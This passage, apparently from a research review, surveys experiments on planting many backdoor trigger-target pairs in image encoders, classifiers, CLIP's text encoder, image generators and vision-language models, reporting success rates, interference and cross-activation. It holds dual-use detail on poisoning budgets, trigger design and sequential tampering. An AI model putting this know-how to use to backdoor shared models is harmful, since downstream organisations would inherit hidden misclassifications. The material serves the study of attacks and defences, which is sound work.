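The number of doctored images probably limits this attacker before the encoder does. By default, a single target took 650 doctored images, 0.5% of the training set. The ASR rose quickly with the share of doctored images and then levelled off. Dividing the 650 among ten targets would leave 65 for each, which may be too few. Larger training sets may also make the attack harder. With 0.5% of the images doctored, the ASR for one target was 89.9% when the encoder was trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but 74.9% when it was trained on all of ImageNet.

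Data poisoning also gives the attacker less precise control over the features of triggered images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, a 2025 paper on CLIP encoders, reports that two poisoning attacks brought triggered images only slightly closer to a chosen image. That is usually enough to reach a broad class, but it would hinder an attacker who wanted separate triggers for two similar speed-limit signs, whose features are close together.

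*PoisonedEncoder*, by Liu, Jia and Gong, describes an attack that uses no trigger. It poisons the encoder's training data so that several downstream classifiers mislabel particular unaltered images the attacker chooses. Such an encoder has to store errors about individual images instead of a rule that applies to any image with a trigger, so the number of images it can cause classifiers to mislabel would not translate into a number of pairs.

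### Newer attacks and single targets

Much of the later work varies the trigger, the encoder or the defence but puts only one target in each encoder, so it cannot show whether targets interfere with each other. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a detection method, covers four attacks on image encoders, each with one trigger and one target, such as "banana" or "plane". *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) applies Jia and colleagues' attack to CLIP with trucks, stop signs and the digit zero as targets, but in separate runs. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses only "umbrella" as a target, and *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* defines a CLIP backdoor in terms of one trigger and one target concept.

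*GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) hides an invisible message in each image, so the trigger's exact pattern varies from image to image. Its loss sums over several pairs, like the one in *BadEncoder*, but the trigger depends only on the image and not on the pair. With two pairs, the loss as written would pull the same triggered image towards two different targets. The main results cover one pair at a time, so the formula alone is not evidence that the attack works with several targets.

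Those results also show that capacity depends heavily on the kind of trigger. On an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden-message trigger reached an ASR of 96.57% on everyday objects but only 65.19% on traffic signs. On house numbers it reached 24.41%, hardly above the 20.98% baseline. Accuracy on traffic signs without the trigger fell from 81.84% to 64.92%. If the attacker needs an ASR of 90% and normal accuracy, this encoder could not hold even one such trigger for signs, although the same type of network held three coloured squares with little difficulty.

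### How far the results go

None of these experiments increased the number of pairs until the attack broke down, so the results don't establish how many one encoder can hold. The largest number of separate pairs was five, in a small network.

Whether an encoder "holds" its pairs depends on thresholds that neither Jia and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues set. If every ASR must be at least 90% and accuracy may fall by at most one point, the three-task and five-task encoders both qualify, though the five-task encoder does so narrowly because it lost 0.99 points on Caltech 256. Most of that loss was already present with one pair, which lowered accuracy by 0.71 to 0.76 points. If the minimum ASR is 95%, the three-task encoder fails because of the traffic signs, while the five-task encoder still qualifies. At 99%, the five-task encoder also fails because of the sunflower trigger, whose ASR is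 below 99% even when it is the only trigger in the encoder.

Neither experiment measures ASR over a range of pair counts, which would be far more informative. Each has a result for one pair and a result for several. Combining the three-pair and five-pair results into one curve would be meaningless because the attacks have so little in common. If the decline were linear, Wang and colleagues' matched runs would put the loss at 50 pairs between one and six points. But nothing suggests that it is linear, and the loss could just as well stay negligible up to some number of pairs and then grow steeply.

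Repeated runs are also scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues averaged their main single-target results over three trials, but the multi-target tables in *BadEncoder* and TransTroj give one figure per target and no measure of spread. This matters because results for the same attack can differ widely between papers. Using an encoder trained on STL10, Jia and colleagues reported an ASR of 97.64% on house numbers with a single target. In *GhostEncoder*, the same attack with the same training and test datasets reached 23.37%, below the baseline of 34.48%. The downstream classifiers were not identical, and a poor reference image or an implementation detail could also explain the gap. Whatever the cause, the gap is about fourteen times the largest drop that anyone measured when adding targets.

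Both multi-target experiments also used small encoders. Jia and colleagues attacked Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP with ASRs of 98.93% or more, but only with one pair at a time. A larger network may well hold more pairs because it has more weights to store separate associations in. But it also has more ordinary abilities to preserve, and these tests can't show which matters more.

None of these experiments tested the hardest case, which is many similar targets in one shared classifier. The three tasks in *BadEncoder* and the five in TransTroj each had a separate classifier, so the results can't show whether triggers meant for different tasks would be confused with each other. The one test with a shared classifier used three very different classes. An attacker who wanted stop signs to be classified as any of several speed limits would need many similar targets in the same classifier,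 and based on the geometry, pairs of targets should start to fail there.

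## Experiments that raise the number of targets in other kinds of model

Tests on image encoders have used at most five pairs, but researchers have planted far more targets in other kinds of model. They have put backdoors for thousands of classes in ordinary image classifiers, and 32 in one text encoder. None of these models does quite the same job as an image encoder, so these numbers don't directly show how many targets one could hold.

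### Thousands of classes in one classifier

In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) gave every class of an image classifier its own trigger. The attacker adds triggers to a few images in a labelled training set and changes their labels to the target classes. The victim then trains a classifier from scratch on this data. Earlier attacks of this kind needed hundreds of poisoned images for a single target. At that rate, targeting all 1,000 ImageNet classes would mean poisoning more than a tenth of the training set, so poisoned images for one class have to help the attack on others too.

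Schneider and colleagues gave similar classes similar triggers. They ran sample images of every class through a public model and reduced each class's average features to 30 numbers. They then turned each number into a bit, 1 if it was above the average for all classes and 0 otherwise. The trigger for a class is its 30-bit code, drawn as a small black-and-white grid in the corner of the image. Two breeds of dog would get codes that agree in most positions, while a dog and a lorry would differ in more of them. Once the classifier has learned which kinds of class go with a black square in a certain position, it can more easily learn the triggers of other classes with that square.

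For comparison, Schneider and colleagues also gave each class a random grid unrelated to the other classes' grids. The table gives the mean ASR over all classes. They used a ResNet-18 for the experiment with 1,000 classes and the larger ResNet-101 for the others.

| Target classes | Poisoned images per class | ASR, related codes | ASR, unrelated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
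| 1,000 | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

In the first row, the attacker poisoned only 0.16% of the training set. The 0.1% for unrelated triggers equals the rate for random guessing among 1,000 classes, so those triggers had no effect. The related codes did not reduce ordinary accuracy, which was 68.94% with the backdoor and 68.49% for a clean classifier.

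With two poisoned images per class, the median class had an ASR of 98%, but at least one class had an ASR of zero. At least one class still had an ASR of zero with five images per class. If a capacity of 1,000 requires every pair to work, the related codes fell short in both runs, while the unrelated triggers reached it with eight images per class.

#### How poisoning one class helps another

Schneider and colleagues tested the sharing directly by poisoning a single image in each of 100 classes and varying the number of poisoned images in the other 900. As that number grew, the attack success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to more than 70%, although each still had only one poisoned image.

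The number of classes over which the attacker spread the other poisoned images made little difference. With 4,600 poisoned images in total, the ASR on the 100 classes was 72.77% when the other poisoned images covered 900 classes and 67.72% when they covered only another 100. An organisation would therefore gain little from checking the training images of its most sensitive classes if the attacker can poison the others.

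Unrelated triggers showed no such transfer. A classifier can learn nothing about one random grid from another, so it has to memorise each from its own few images. In these runs, it did so only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit. Since every class had the same number of poisoned images, the classifier tended to learn all the triggers together or none of them. Stopping the training a little earlier could prevent the whole backdoor. The classifier learned the related codes gradually throughout training, so stopping early enough to prevent that would also have greatly reduced its ordinary accuracy.

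### Poison, code length and the model itself

The ASR of unrelated triggers fell from 99.98% with 2,000 target classes to 0.03% with 4,000. The attacker had 12,000 poisoned images in both cases, so the number per class fell from six to three. Across the table, unrelated triggers worked with six or more images per class and failed with five or fewer, regardless of the number of classes. A ResNet-101 can evidently hold 2,000 separate associations. It might also hold 4,000, but no run gave that many classes six images each.

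The number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends on the kind of trigger. When Schneider and colleagues blended the related codes over the whole image instead of putting them in a corner, two poisoned images per class gave an ASR of 0.4%, and eight gave 92.9%.

Code length is a separate limit. Schneider and colleagues attribute the ceiling of about 96% at 1,000 classes to codes that are too short to distinguish every class. Thirty bits allow more than a billion codes, but two similar classes can still get the same code and therefore the same trigger. A longer code would separate them, though the classifier would need more poisoned images to learn it. Duplicates must have been rare at 2,000 classes. The success rates of classes that share a code can add up to at most 100%, so a mean ASR of 99.73% requires at least 1,995 different codes. The codes for the larger datasets came from CLIP,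 which may have separated the classes better.

The drop to 47.31% at 6,000 classes is the hardest to explain. The attacker poisoned two images per class and 0.15% of the data, almost the same as in the 1,000-class run that reached 80.1%, so a smaller budget per class can't explain the 33-point difference. One possible cause is that six times as many classes had to share the same 30 bits. The classifier may also have been closer to its limit. The results can't separate these causes because the two runs also differed in the network, the source of the codes and the length of training.

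Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, later derived triggers from longer, 50-bit codes, again using the similarity between classes, and replaced the visible grids with faint changes to the whole image. They reached ASRs of up to 91.3% over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with as little as 0.16% of the data poisoned. But they designed the triggers to push even a clean classifier towards the target, so, as with TransTroj, part of the success may come from the trigger and not from anything the poisoned model had to store.

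Poisoning too few images can make a network seem unable to hold even ten targets. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied a single trigger whose target depends on what the image shows, so that cats might become trucks while ships become frogs. With 0.2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR in a ResNet-18 was 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten. With 5% poisoned, it was 97.4% for one target and 87.6% for five, so the gap between one and five shrank from 37 points to 10. A better assignment of classes to targets also raised the ASR by up to 28%, with no change to the network. The 43.8% ASR for ten targets is very unlikely to be due to a lack of capacity, since the same type of network held 1,000 unrelated triggers.

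#### Why a classifier is an easier host

All these classifiers had an advantage over a tampered encoder because their last layer was trained on the triggered images along with the rest of the data. Images with the same trigger could form a new cluster anywhere in feature space, and the last layer would learn to give that cluster the target label. A head trained only on clean photographs can't learn this, so a tampered encoder has to move triggered images to where the target class already lies.

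The results for unrelated triggers suggest that a ResNet can learn to recognise 1,000 or 2,000 different patches. An encoder with many backdoors would also have to map each patch to a target fixed in advance and remain useful for tasks the attacker has never seen, and the results don't show that a ResNet can do this. Schneider and colleagues also trained every model from scratch and left open how the attack would work on large pretrained models such as CLIP.

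### A text encoder with 32 backdoors

CLIP's text encoder is more like an image encoder than a classifier is. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use it to turn a written prompt into vectors, which a second network uses to generate the picture. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) tampered with only the text encoder. Their triggers were single characters, such as a Cyrillic "o" that looks just like the Latin one.

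The training objective resembled the one in *BadEncoder*, with a target prompt in place of the reference image. The image generator had never trained on triggered prompts, so the text encoder had to map them to vectors from which the generator would already produce the intended image. A backdoored image encoder has to meet the same requirement when its features go to a head trained only on clean data.

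Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder. When each target replaced the whole prompt, adding backdoors weakened the attack: the vectors of triggered prompts became less tightly clustered. The researchers increased the number of poisoned training examples in proportion to the number of backdoors, so a shortage of examples per backdoor is an unlikely cause. Even with 32 backdoors, the generator reliably drew the intended content. In an image search engine using the same encoder, 32 versions of one query, differing only in the trigger character, returned pictures close to the 32 targets. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, measured with the clean image encoder, fell only slightly. Backdoors that changed just one attribute, such as making the picture black and white, did not clearly weaken as their number grew.

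This is probably the most relevant evidence that an image encoder could hold a few dozen pairs, but text triggers are easier to tell apart. An unusual character reaches the text encoder as its own token or tokens, so the triggers are distinct before the first layer. An image encoder receives only pixels and has to find the trigger among them, whatever else the picture contains. Struppek and colleagues also measured success mainly by similarity scores, which can't be compared with a minimum ASR such as 90%.

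### Ten backdoors in an image generator

In *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) split the backdoor between the text encoder and the image generator, so that it works only if a user combines the two tampered parts. Increasing the number of backdoors to ten, each with its own trigger, only slightly reduced the attack's success and the quality of ordinary pictures.

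However, the test used just two kinds of target, a preset cartoon and the style of Van Gogh. Ten triggers are easier to accommodate with two results than with ten, because confusing two triggers does no harm if they have the same target. This doesn't help an attacker who wants a different error from each organisation. Jiang and colleagues also altered the generator to respond to the tampered encoder, whereas someone attacking an image encoder has no control over the head.

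*PersGuard* (2025) describes backdoors that protect pictures by making an image generator produce something else if someone fine-tunes it on those pictures. When one model had backdoors for a dog, a backpack and a toy, the generated pictures were slightly less similar to the intended replacements than when each backdoor was alone. The similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.94 to 0.91 for the dog, from 0.82 to 0.78 for the backpack and from 0.97 to 0.92 for the toy.

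As the number of protected pictures grew, protection stayed stable when the pictures came from different categories and declined mildly when they all showed faces. The decline suggests difficulty in telling similar triggers apart more than a shortage of room for targets. The faces were the backdoor's triggers, and in a separate test with five people, every face had the same replacement, Superman.

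### When the triggers get mixed up

This difficulty is easier to see in vision-language models, which use an image encoder and a language model to answer questions about pictures in words. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted up to eight targets in such models, each a caption about, for example, a particular person or road sign. They measured both ASR and how often cross-activation occurred.

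The table compares two kinds of trigger in the model LLaVA-1.5. One is a faint wave pattern, shifted by a different amount for each target. The other is MTAttack's own trigger, designed so that images with different triggers lie far apart in the encoder's feature space.

| Targets | ASR, wave patterns | Cross-activation | ASR, MTAttack | Cross-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.00% | – | 99.90% | – |
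| 2 | 51.10% | 45.40% | 98.45% | 1.55% |
| 4 | 27.93% | 69.43% | 98.13% | 1.85% |
| 8 | – | – | 96.83% | 3.16% |

With the wave patterns, nearly every triggered image still produced one of the attacker's captions, but the caption matched the trigger only about half the time with two targets and about a quarter of the time with four, hardly better than chance. The model had learned to detect triggers but not to distinguish between them. MTAttack's triggers largely avoided this problem. They rarely failed with eight targets, and almost all of those failures produced a caption meant for another trigger.

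Triggers don't always need an elaborate design. Different pictures of Hello Kitty, blended faintly into the image, still had an ASR of 92.75% with eight targets. With so few targets, the choice of triggers matters far more than how many there are. Mix-ups don't explain every decline, though, since they were almost absent in the speaker-recognition test with 50 targets.

Wang, Pang and colleagues say that public image encoders are used in vision-language models without further tuning. If so, the language side has to store the link between trigger and caption, and the encoder only has to distinguish the triggers. An untampered encoder can evidently distinguish eight well-designed ones. As in the classifiers, triggered images didn't have to resemble the target, because training linked the caption to them wherever they were in feature space.

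### A stored list or a learned rule

In all the attacks on vision-language models so far, the attacker had to choose the targets before training. Lin, Jin and colleagues (August 2026) removed that restriction in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* with what they call a programmable backdoor. They trained the model on many different triggers with matching captions, so that memorising any particular one was of little use. The model instead learned a general rule to describe the content conveyed by the trigger and ignore the rest of the picture. The attacker can therefore choose a new caption after training.

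Lin, Jin and colleagues tested this with triggers and captions held out of training. They counted an attack as successful if the model's caption had a similarity in meaning to the target of at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, they extended MTAttack to ten pairs, one of which they held out, and adapted TrojVLM, an older attack, to several targets.

| Attack | ASR, pairs seen in training | ASR, held-out pairs |
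|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM, several targets | 97.57% | 0% |
| MTAttack | 100% | 0% |
| Programmable, visible trigger | 97.29% | 92.00% |
| Programmable, disguised trigger | 90.57% | 86.00% |

The backdoor accounts for only part of the 92%, because the visible trigger shows the content of the target caption, and a clean model already described that content 43.33% of the time. With the disguised trigger, the clean model did so only 1.67% of the time, so nearly all of the 86% comes from the backdoor. Disguised triggers also worked in Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2, with ASRs of 77.67% and 82.33%. In a further test with 200 arbitrary captions, the ASR was 83.68%.

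These figures don't measure the capacity of an image encoder. In the main setup, the vision encoder stayed frozen while the language part was trained, so the tampered model had the same encoder as the clean one.

The distinction between a list of pairs and a rule does carry over. MTAttack stored a list, which is why it succeeded every time on the pairs in training and never on the new one. The model has to learn each pair in a list separately, so adding a target requires more training. The number of pairs that fit is a meaningful limit for a list, but a rule is limited by how precisely a trigger can specify the target. When Lin, Jin and colleagues took the visible triggers from pictures of 32 × 32 pixels instead of 64 × 64, the ASR on held-out pairs fell from 92.00% to 72.33%, which they attributed to the lower resolution.

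The related codes in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* fall somewhere between a general rule and separate memorization of each target. If one poisoned image is enough for an ASR above 70%, the classifier must have learned most of what it needed for that class from other classes, so it did not memorize the thousand working codes separately. The unrelated triggers are better evidence that a model can store many separate associations, even though their attack was weaker when poisoned images were scarce. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* is the furthest from a general rule, because each target image probably needs its own local shift of the decision boundary, and nothing learned for one image helps with the next.

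In the encoder attacks with three and five pairs, each pair had its own trigger and reference images, so the encoder learned a list of pairs. It is unclear whether an encoder could instead learn a general rule, producing features of whatever the trigger specifies rather than what the picture shows. In a vision-language model, the language part can learn to follow the trigger, but a small classifier head trained on clean photographs can't, so the encoder would have to apply the rule by itself. None of these experiments tested whether it could. If it can, the number of pairs would understate the danger to organisations that share an encoder, because the attacker would not have to guess their classes before releasing it.

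## Tests of how several backdoors affect each other

An attack success rate covers one trigger on the task the attacker meant it for. To find out how backdoors affect each other, one also has to try every trigger on every other task. For the sign company, the mapping company and the picture archive, three triggers and three classifiers give nine combinations. Jia and colleagues published the three on the diagonal:

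| Trigger and its target | Traffic-sign classifier | House-number classifier | Everyday-object classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, "priority sign" | 93.35% | not reported | not reported |
| Green square, "one" | not reported | 100% | not reported |
| Purple square, "truck" | not reported | not reported | 100% |

The other six cells need a different measurement, because a house-number classifier has no "priority sign" class to predict. Cross-activation can be measured as the share of house numbers with the white square that the classifier labels "one", the attacker's target for that task. Another useful figure is the share given whichever digit the classifier predicts most often. Both figures should be compared with those for a clean encoder, since a purple square of 10 × 10 pixels in the middle of a 32 × 32 image may change the prediction just by covering the digit. The diagonal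 cells should be compared with runs in which each trigger is alone in its encoder.

### Why a trigger for signs may disrupt house numbers

The white square probably affects the mapping company, because the attack moves any image with that square close to a priority sign in feature space. When Jia and colleagues used the same square to trigger "one", it worked on 99.14% of house-number photographs, even though they had added the square only to CIFAR-10 images during the attack.

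The house-number head was never trained on priority signs, but it outputs a digit for every vector it receives. If the vectors are all nearly the same, the digit will usually be the same too, and so wrong for most photographs.

*SSL-WM* (2022) uses this effect to let the owner of an encoder prove that a classifier was built on it. The owner trains the encoder to give similar feature vectors to all images with a certain pattern, without choosing a target class. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on such an encoder. In every downstream task, the classifier gave the same label to more than 85% of the images with the pattern, while with a clean encoder the most common label covered only 10% to 15%. However, *SSL-WM* trained the encoder on images from several kinds of task to help the pattern transfer, so an ordinary backdoor might have a weaker effect.

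The attacker doesn't choose which digit the white square produces, but could find out by trying the square on the finished system. If the digit happens to be "one", the table will show strong cross-activation even though the encoder keeps the white and green squares apart. This would happen by chance a tenth of the time if all ten digits were equally likely. The feature vectors would distinguish this coincidence from real confusion between triggers, which would put images with the white square near the reference image for "one" and not near the priority sign.

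### Ten triggers planted together

Nobody appears to have published a full table of this kind for an image encoder. The most detailed evidence on how backdoors interact comes from ordinary classifiers. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten types of trigger by adding them to labelled training images and changing the labels. The triggers included a single altered pixel, a small checkerboard, a colour filter, faint stripes and a slight warping of the image. They tested convolutional networks, such as ResNet, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 and 20 classes of ImageNet.

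In the parallel attack, the classifier learned all ten triggers at once, each from its own share of the poisoned images. Li, He and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the target class: one class shared by all the triggers, the class after the image's true class on the list, or a random class. They describe the last rule only as random labels, but the high success rates make sense only if each trigger kept a single target class. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten triggers and four networks.

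| Training images poisoned | Images per trigger | One shared target | Next class on the list | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed between 95% and 96.2% throughout, so the triggers did little harm to the classifier's normal work.

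For a ResNet-18 with one shared target, the average ASR was 97.96% when each trigger was used alone and 97.95% when they were used together. Individual triggers changed more, with the single pixel falling from 96.62% to 94.53% and the stripes rising from 92.34% to 99.56%. This is weak evidence about multi-target backdoors, because the results can't reveal mix-ups between triggers when the target is shared.

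Random targets are closer than a shared target to what someone attacking three organisations needs. With 10% of the images poisoned, the average was 12 points lower with random targets, but most of the loss came from two triggers. The checkerboard reached only 51.61%, and a slightly altered version of it reached 41.76%. The other eight averaged 96.3%, compared with 98.1% when all the triggers shared a target.

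The two checkerboards' success rates add up to about 93%, and to between 90% and 96% in each of the four networks. This would be expected if the classifier nearly always detected a checkerboard but could not distinguish the two versions. The faint wave patterns in vision-language models failed in the same way. Li, He and colleagues don't report which wrong classes the failures produced, so confusion is an inference. It fits their results on the ImageNet subset, which do not include the altered checkerboard. There, the plain one reached 83.9% in a ResNet-50 and 99.0% in a vision transformer with random targets.

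The low figures in the bottom rows may have little to do with interference. Ten images are few for any trigger, and Li, He and colleagues attribute the figures to weak triggers rather than a conflict between them. Checking this would require runs with a single trigger and the same ten images.

#### Company can help or hurt

Other tests differ even on whether backdoors strengthen or weaken each other. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), a single-pixel trigger failed completely when it was the only one in a traffic-sign classifier, but reached an ASR of more than 90% when other attacks poisoned the same data. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021), by contrast, independent attackers poisoned one dataset at the same rate, and each attacker's success dropped when there were several. The paper suggests that additional attackers act as a natural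 defence.

*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) tests backdoors from attackers who don't know of each other. This can happen in federated learning because many participants train one shared model on their own data. In one test, the average attack success rate fell from 97.38% with one attacker to 84.38% with two. As the number of attackers grew, success fell on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet but rose on CIFAR-10, so the number of backdoors alone is evidently a poor predictor of how well each will work.

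A backdoor's strength on its own may be a better predictor of how much it weakens alongside others. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models four triggers for four different behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or stating the model's identity. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, all four worked almost as well together as they did alone. In Gemma 2, only the access-control trigger lost much of its effect when combined with the others. It had also been the least reliable on its own, with a success rate of 82%, compared with 94% to 100% for the other three. The traffic-sign trigger that lost five points in Jia and colleagues' encoder was likewise the weakest to begin with.

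### Triggers planted one after another

Order matters much more when the attacks happen in sequence. Li, He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one trigger for ten passes through the data, then continued with the next trigger, and so on. The single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 91.85% just after it was introduced. This fell to 40.95% after the checkerboard trigger and to 2.48% after a third. Almost every trigger weakened once others followed.

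This is overwriting, and the usual explanation is that a network loses what it learned from data it is no longer trained on. In joint training, a step that weakens one backdoor raises that backdoor's training loss, so later steps repair the damage. If later training includes no images with the old trigger, nothing repairs it. This explanation is hard to square with the paper's formula, which keeps the earlier poisoned images in the training set during later rounds. By the end, training would use much the same data as the parallel attack, where the triggers coexisted. The overwriting would be easier to understand if each round had in practice used only the new trigger's images, or very few of the old ones.

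Some weakened triggers recovered. The checkerboard, for example, had fallen to 45% but returned to 100% when the attackers added a trigger called Dynamic, whose pattern varies from image to image. Li, He and colleagues suggest that traces of an old backdoor remain in the weights and that training on a similar pattern revives them. A backdoor that seems to have disappeared after later training may therefore return.

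In the same experiment, some triggers also activated backdoors other than their own. The Trojan trigger, a patch with a computed pattern, activated the Dynamic backdoor on 93.66% of images, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor on 79.18%. The Trojan trigger also activated the checkerboard backdoor every time. Li, He and colleagues attribute this to similar pixel patterns. That is plausible for patches, but it less obviously explains their finding that a picture blended over the whole image also activated the checkerboard backdoor every time.

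It is unclear how much this cross-activation would hinder an attacker, because the paper does not state whether the triggers in the sequence had the same target. If their targets differed, one trigger might cause the mapping company's system to make the error that the attacker had planned for another.

#### Several triggers in one image

In a third experiment, Li, He and colleagues blended four triggers with the same target into each poisoned image. The mixture had an ASR of at least 90%, but the triggers did not work equally well on their own. The colour filter alone reached 96.70% early in training and settled at 52.86%, while the warping fell from 45.81% to 21.37%. Two triggers that were not in the mixture also worked for a while and then stopped.

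The order in which the triggers were blended also mattered. Under the paper's formula, each new trigger partly covers the previous ones, so the first of four keeps less than half the weight of the last. Because these triggers work towards a common target, the results give little idea of how a classifier would label a photograph with both a white square for "priority sign" and a green square for some other sign.

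### Ten independent edits to a face-recognition model

Sequential attacks need not overwrite each other if the attackers edit the weights directly instead of retraining the model. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) showed this with FaceNet, a model that turns a photograph of a face into a vector of 512 numbers. FaceNet treats two photographs as showing the same person if the angle between their vectors is small enough.

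The backdoors have no triggers. One kind makes the model fail to recognise a chosen person in any two photographs. The photographs of that person normally have feature vectors that point in roughly the same direction v. The edit removes this direction from the feature space, so that a vector x becomes

$$Px = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

where v has length 1. The chosen person's vectors lose most of what they had in common, and the remainders point in many directions. Other people's vectors are almost perpendicular to v and so change very little.

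Zehavi and colleagues also calculated how little. For two vectors with the same component along v,

$$1 - \cos(Px_1, Px_2) = \frac{1 - \cos(x_1, x_2)}{\cos^2\varphi}$$

where φ is the angle between either vector and the space perpendicular to v. For a random direction in 512 dimensions, cos²φ averages 511/512, so one edit changes the left-hand side by only about 0.2%. If ten people's directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, ten edits change it by about 2%.

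The experimental results match this calculation. Zehavi and colleagues chose ten celebrities and measured the ASR, here the share of photograph pairs that the model failed to match. With one backdoor at a time, the ASR was between 97.02% and 98.31%. They then installed all ten backdoors in the same model, one after another, without adjusting any of them for the others. The lowest ASR was 96.39%, and no backdoor's ASR changed by more than 1.01 percentage points. Accuracy in recognizing other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%.

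All ten success rates fell, by about half a point on average, so the backdoors interfered with each other very slightly. The ten backdoors changed ordinary accuracy by a total of 0.28 points when installed separately, but lowered it by 0.48 points when installed together. Zehavi and colleagues expect a gradual decline with more backdoors, because removing several directions also removes every combination of them, and other people's faces may lie close to one of those combinations.

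A different kind of edit makes the model treat two people as the same person, which is closer to an attack with a target class. When one model contained four such pairs, three of the success rates fell by at most 0.56 points and the fourth rose by 0.93. Accuracy fell to 98.98%.

Using trigger patches would be harder for an attacker. A well-trained face model already gives each person a separate direction, and the edit only has to remove it or merge it with another. A white square has no such direction leading to priority signs, so the encoder has to learn to detect the square in any picture, which changes many layers. Zehavi and colleagues also edited a final linear layer, whereas the features of a standard ResNet come from an average with no such layer after it. Their result is therefore good evidence that separate changes to one feature space can coexist, but it provides little evidence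 about whether trained trigger detectors can.

### When two parties tamper with the same encoder

Two attackers might well backdoor the same encoder, one after the other, before anyone uses it. For example, the first could plant a backdoor with the white square as its trigger and priority signs as its target. The second could then download that encoder, believing it to be clean, and add a backdoor with the green square as its trigger and the digit one as its target. No published experiment appears to have tested this with two different triggers and targets in an image encoder.

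The later attacker's loss keeps the encoder's features for ordinary images and the new reference image close to what they were. It has no term for images with the white square, because the later attacker doesn't know about that trigger. The loss would therefore neither directly remove the earlier backdoor nor protect it. The sequential tests on classifiers suggest that the earlier backdoor would weaken, but an encoder might forget less, because those classifiers had no loss term that held their features in place.

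If both attackers chose the white square, the later training would move the same triggered images away from the priority sign and towards the digit one, and the earlier attack would probably fail. This could realistically happen, since a white square in the corner is a common trigger.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues came closest to testing how backdoors affect each other. They put their ownership mark into an encoder, then attacked that encoder with Jia and colleagues' method, using the same trigger as the mark. The new backdoor had an ASR above 80%. The mark remained detectable in all eight downstream tasks, and the statistical evidence for it became stronger in seven of them.

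That does not show that the mark survived, because the ownership test measures whether adding the trigger changes a classifier's predictions, and a new backdoor with the same trigger changes them too. Jiang, Gao and colleagues explain the stronger evidence in a similar way. An experiment with two different triggers would avoid the problem.

Ordinary accuracy fell in all eight tasks after the attack, by between 0.3 and 14.4 points. On traffic signs, it fell from 76.44% to 68.81%. Jia and colleagues' attack on a clean encoder usually changed accuracy by less than one point, so users may find a second round of tampering easier to notice. But the same attack was not run on an unmarked encoder, so the settings may have caused the drop.

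Changes from separate parties can also end up in one model without either party retraining the other's. Users can download a task vector, the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, and add it to their own copy of CLIP to give it a new skill. *BADTV* (2025) describes backdoors hidden in such vectors. A user who added vectors from two suppliers would combine changes that nobody had trained together. This resembles the independent edits to the face model, except that task vectors can change every layer, and nothing ensures that their changes are perpendicular.

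## Tests of whether each downstream model inherits its backdoor

A supplier who tampers with an encoder does not control or see what users build on it, or how they build it. The same trigger can therefore work almost every time in one organisation's system and be useless to the attacker in another's, even though both use the same encoder.

### What the task and its head have to supply

A backdoor can make a downstream classifier predict "truck" only if the classifier's task has a truck class and the classifier correctly classifies the attacker's reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs. The one that was correctly classified gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.73%, while the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so one correctly classified photograph was enough.

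The 0.23% ASR is oddly low, because about a tenth of the 8,000 test images really are trucks and the clean classifier labelled 10.38% of the images with the white square as trucks. With the bad reference photograph, only about 18 images got that label, so the classifier must have mislabelled at least 780 real trucks. The tampered encoder had evidently moved the triggered images to a region of feature space that the head labels as something else. The classifier avoids the error the attacker chose but still goes wrong when the square appears, so an ASR near zero does not prove that a model has inherited nothing.

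Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using a single dog photograph as the reference. One photograph gave an ASR of only 6.43% because the downstream model did not recognise it as a dog. By default, they average the features of ten photographs to reduce the effect of one bad choice.

Two organisations with the same task may also get different results from the same pair. Each trains its own head on its own pictures, so a reference image near the edge of its class could be classified correctly by only one of the heads.

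### Frozen, zero-shot and fine-tuned use

With OpenAI's CLIP, the ASR hardly depended on how the user applied the encoder. Jia and colleagues planted one pair at a time with their BadEncoder attack and tested each with both trained heads and captions. Wang and colleagues did the same with TransTroj and also fine-tuned the whole image encoder. The table gives the ASRs.

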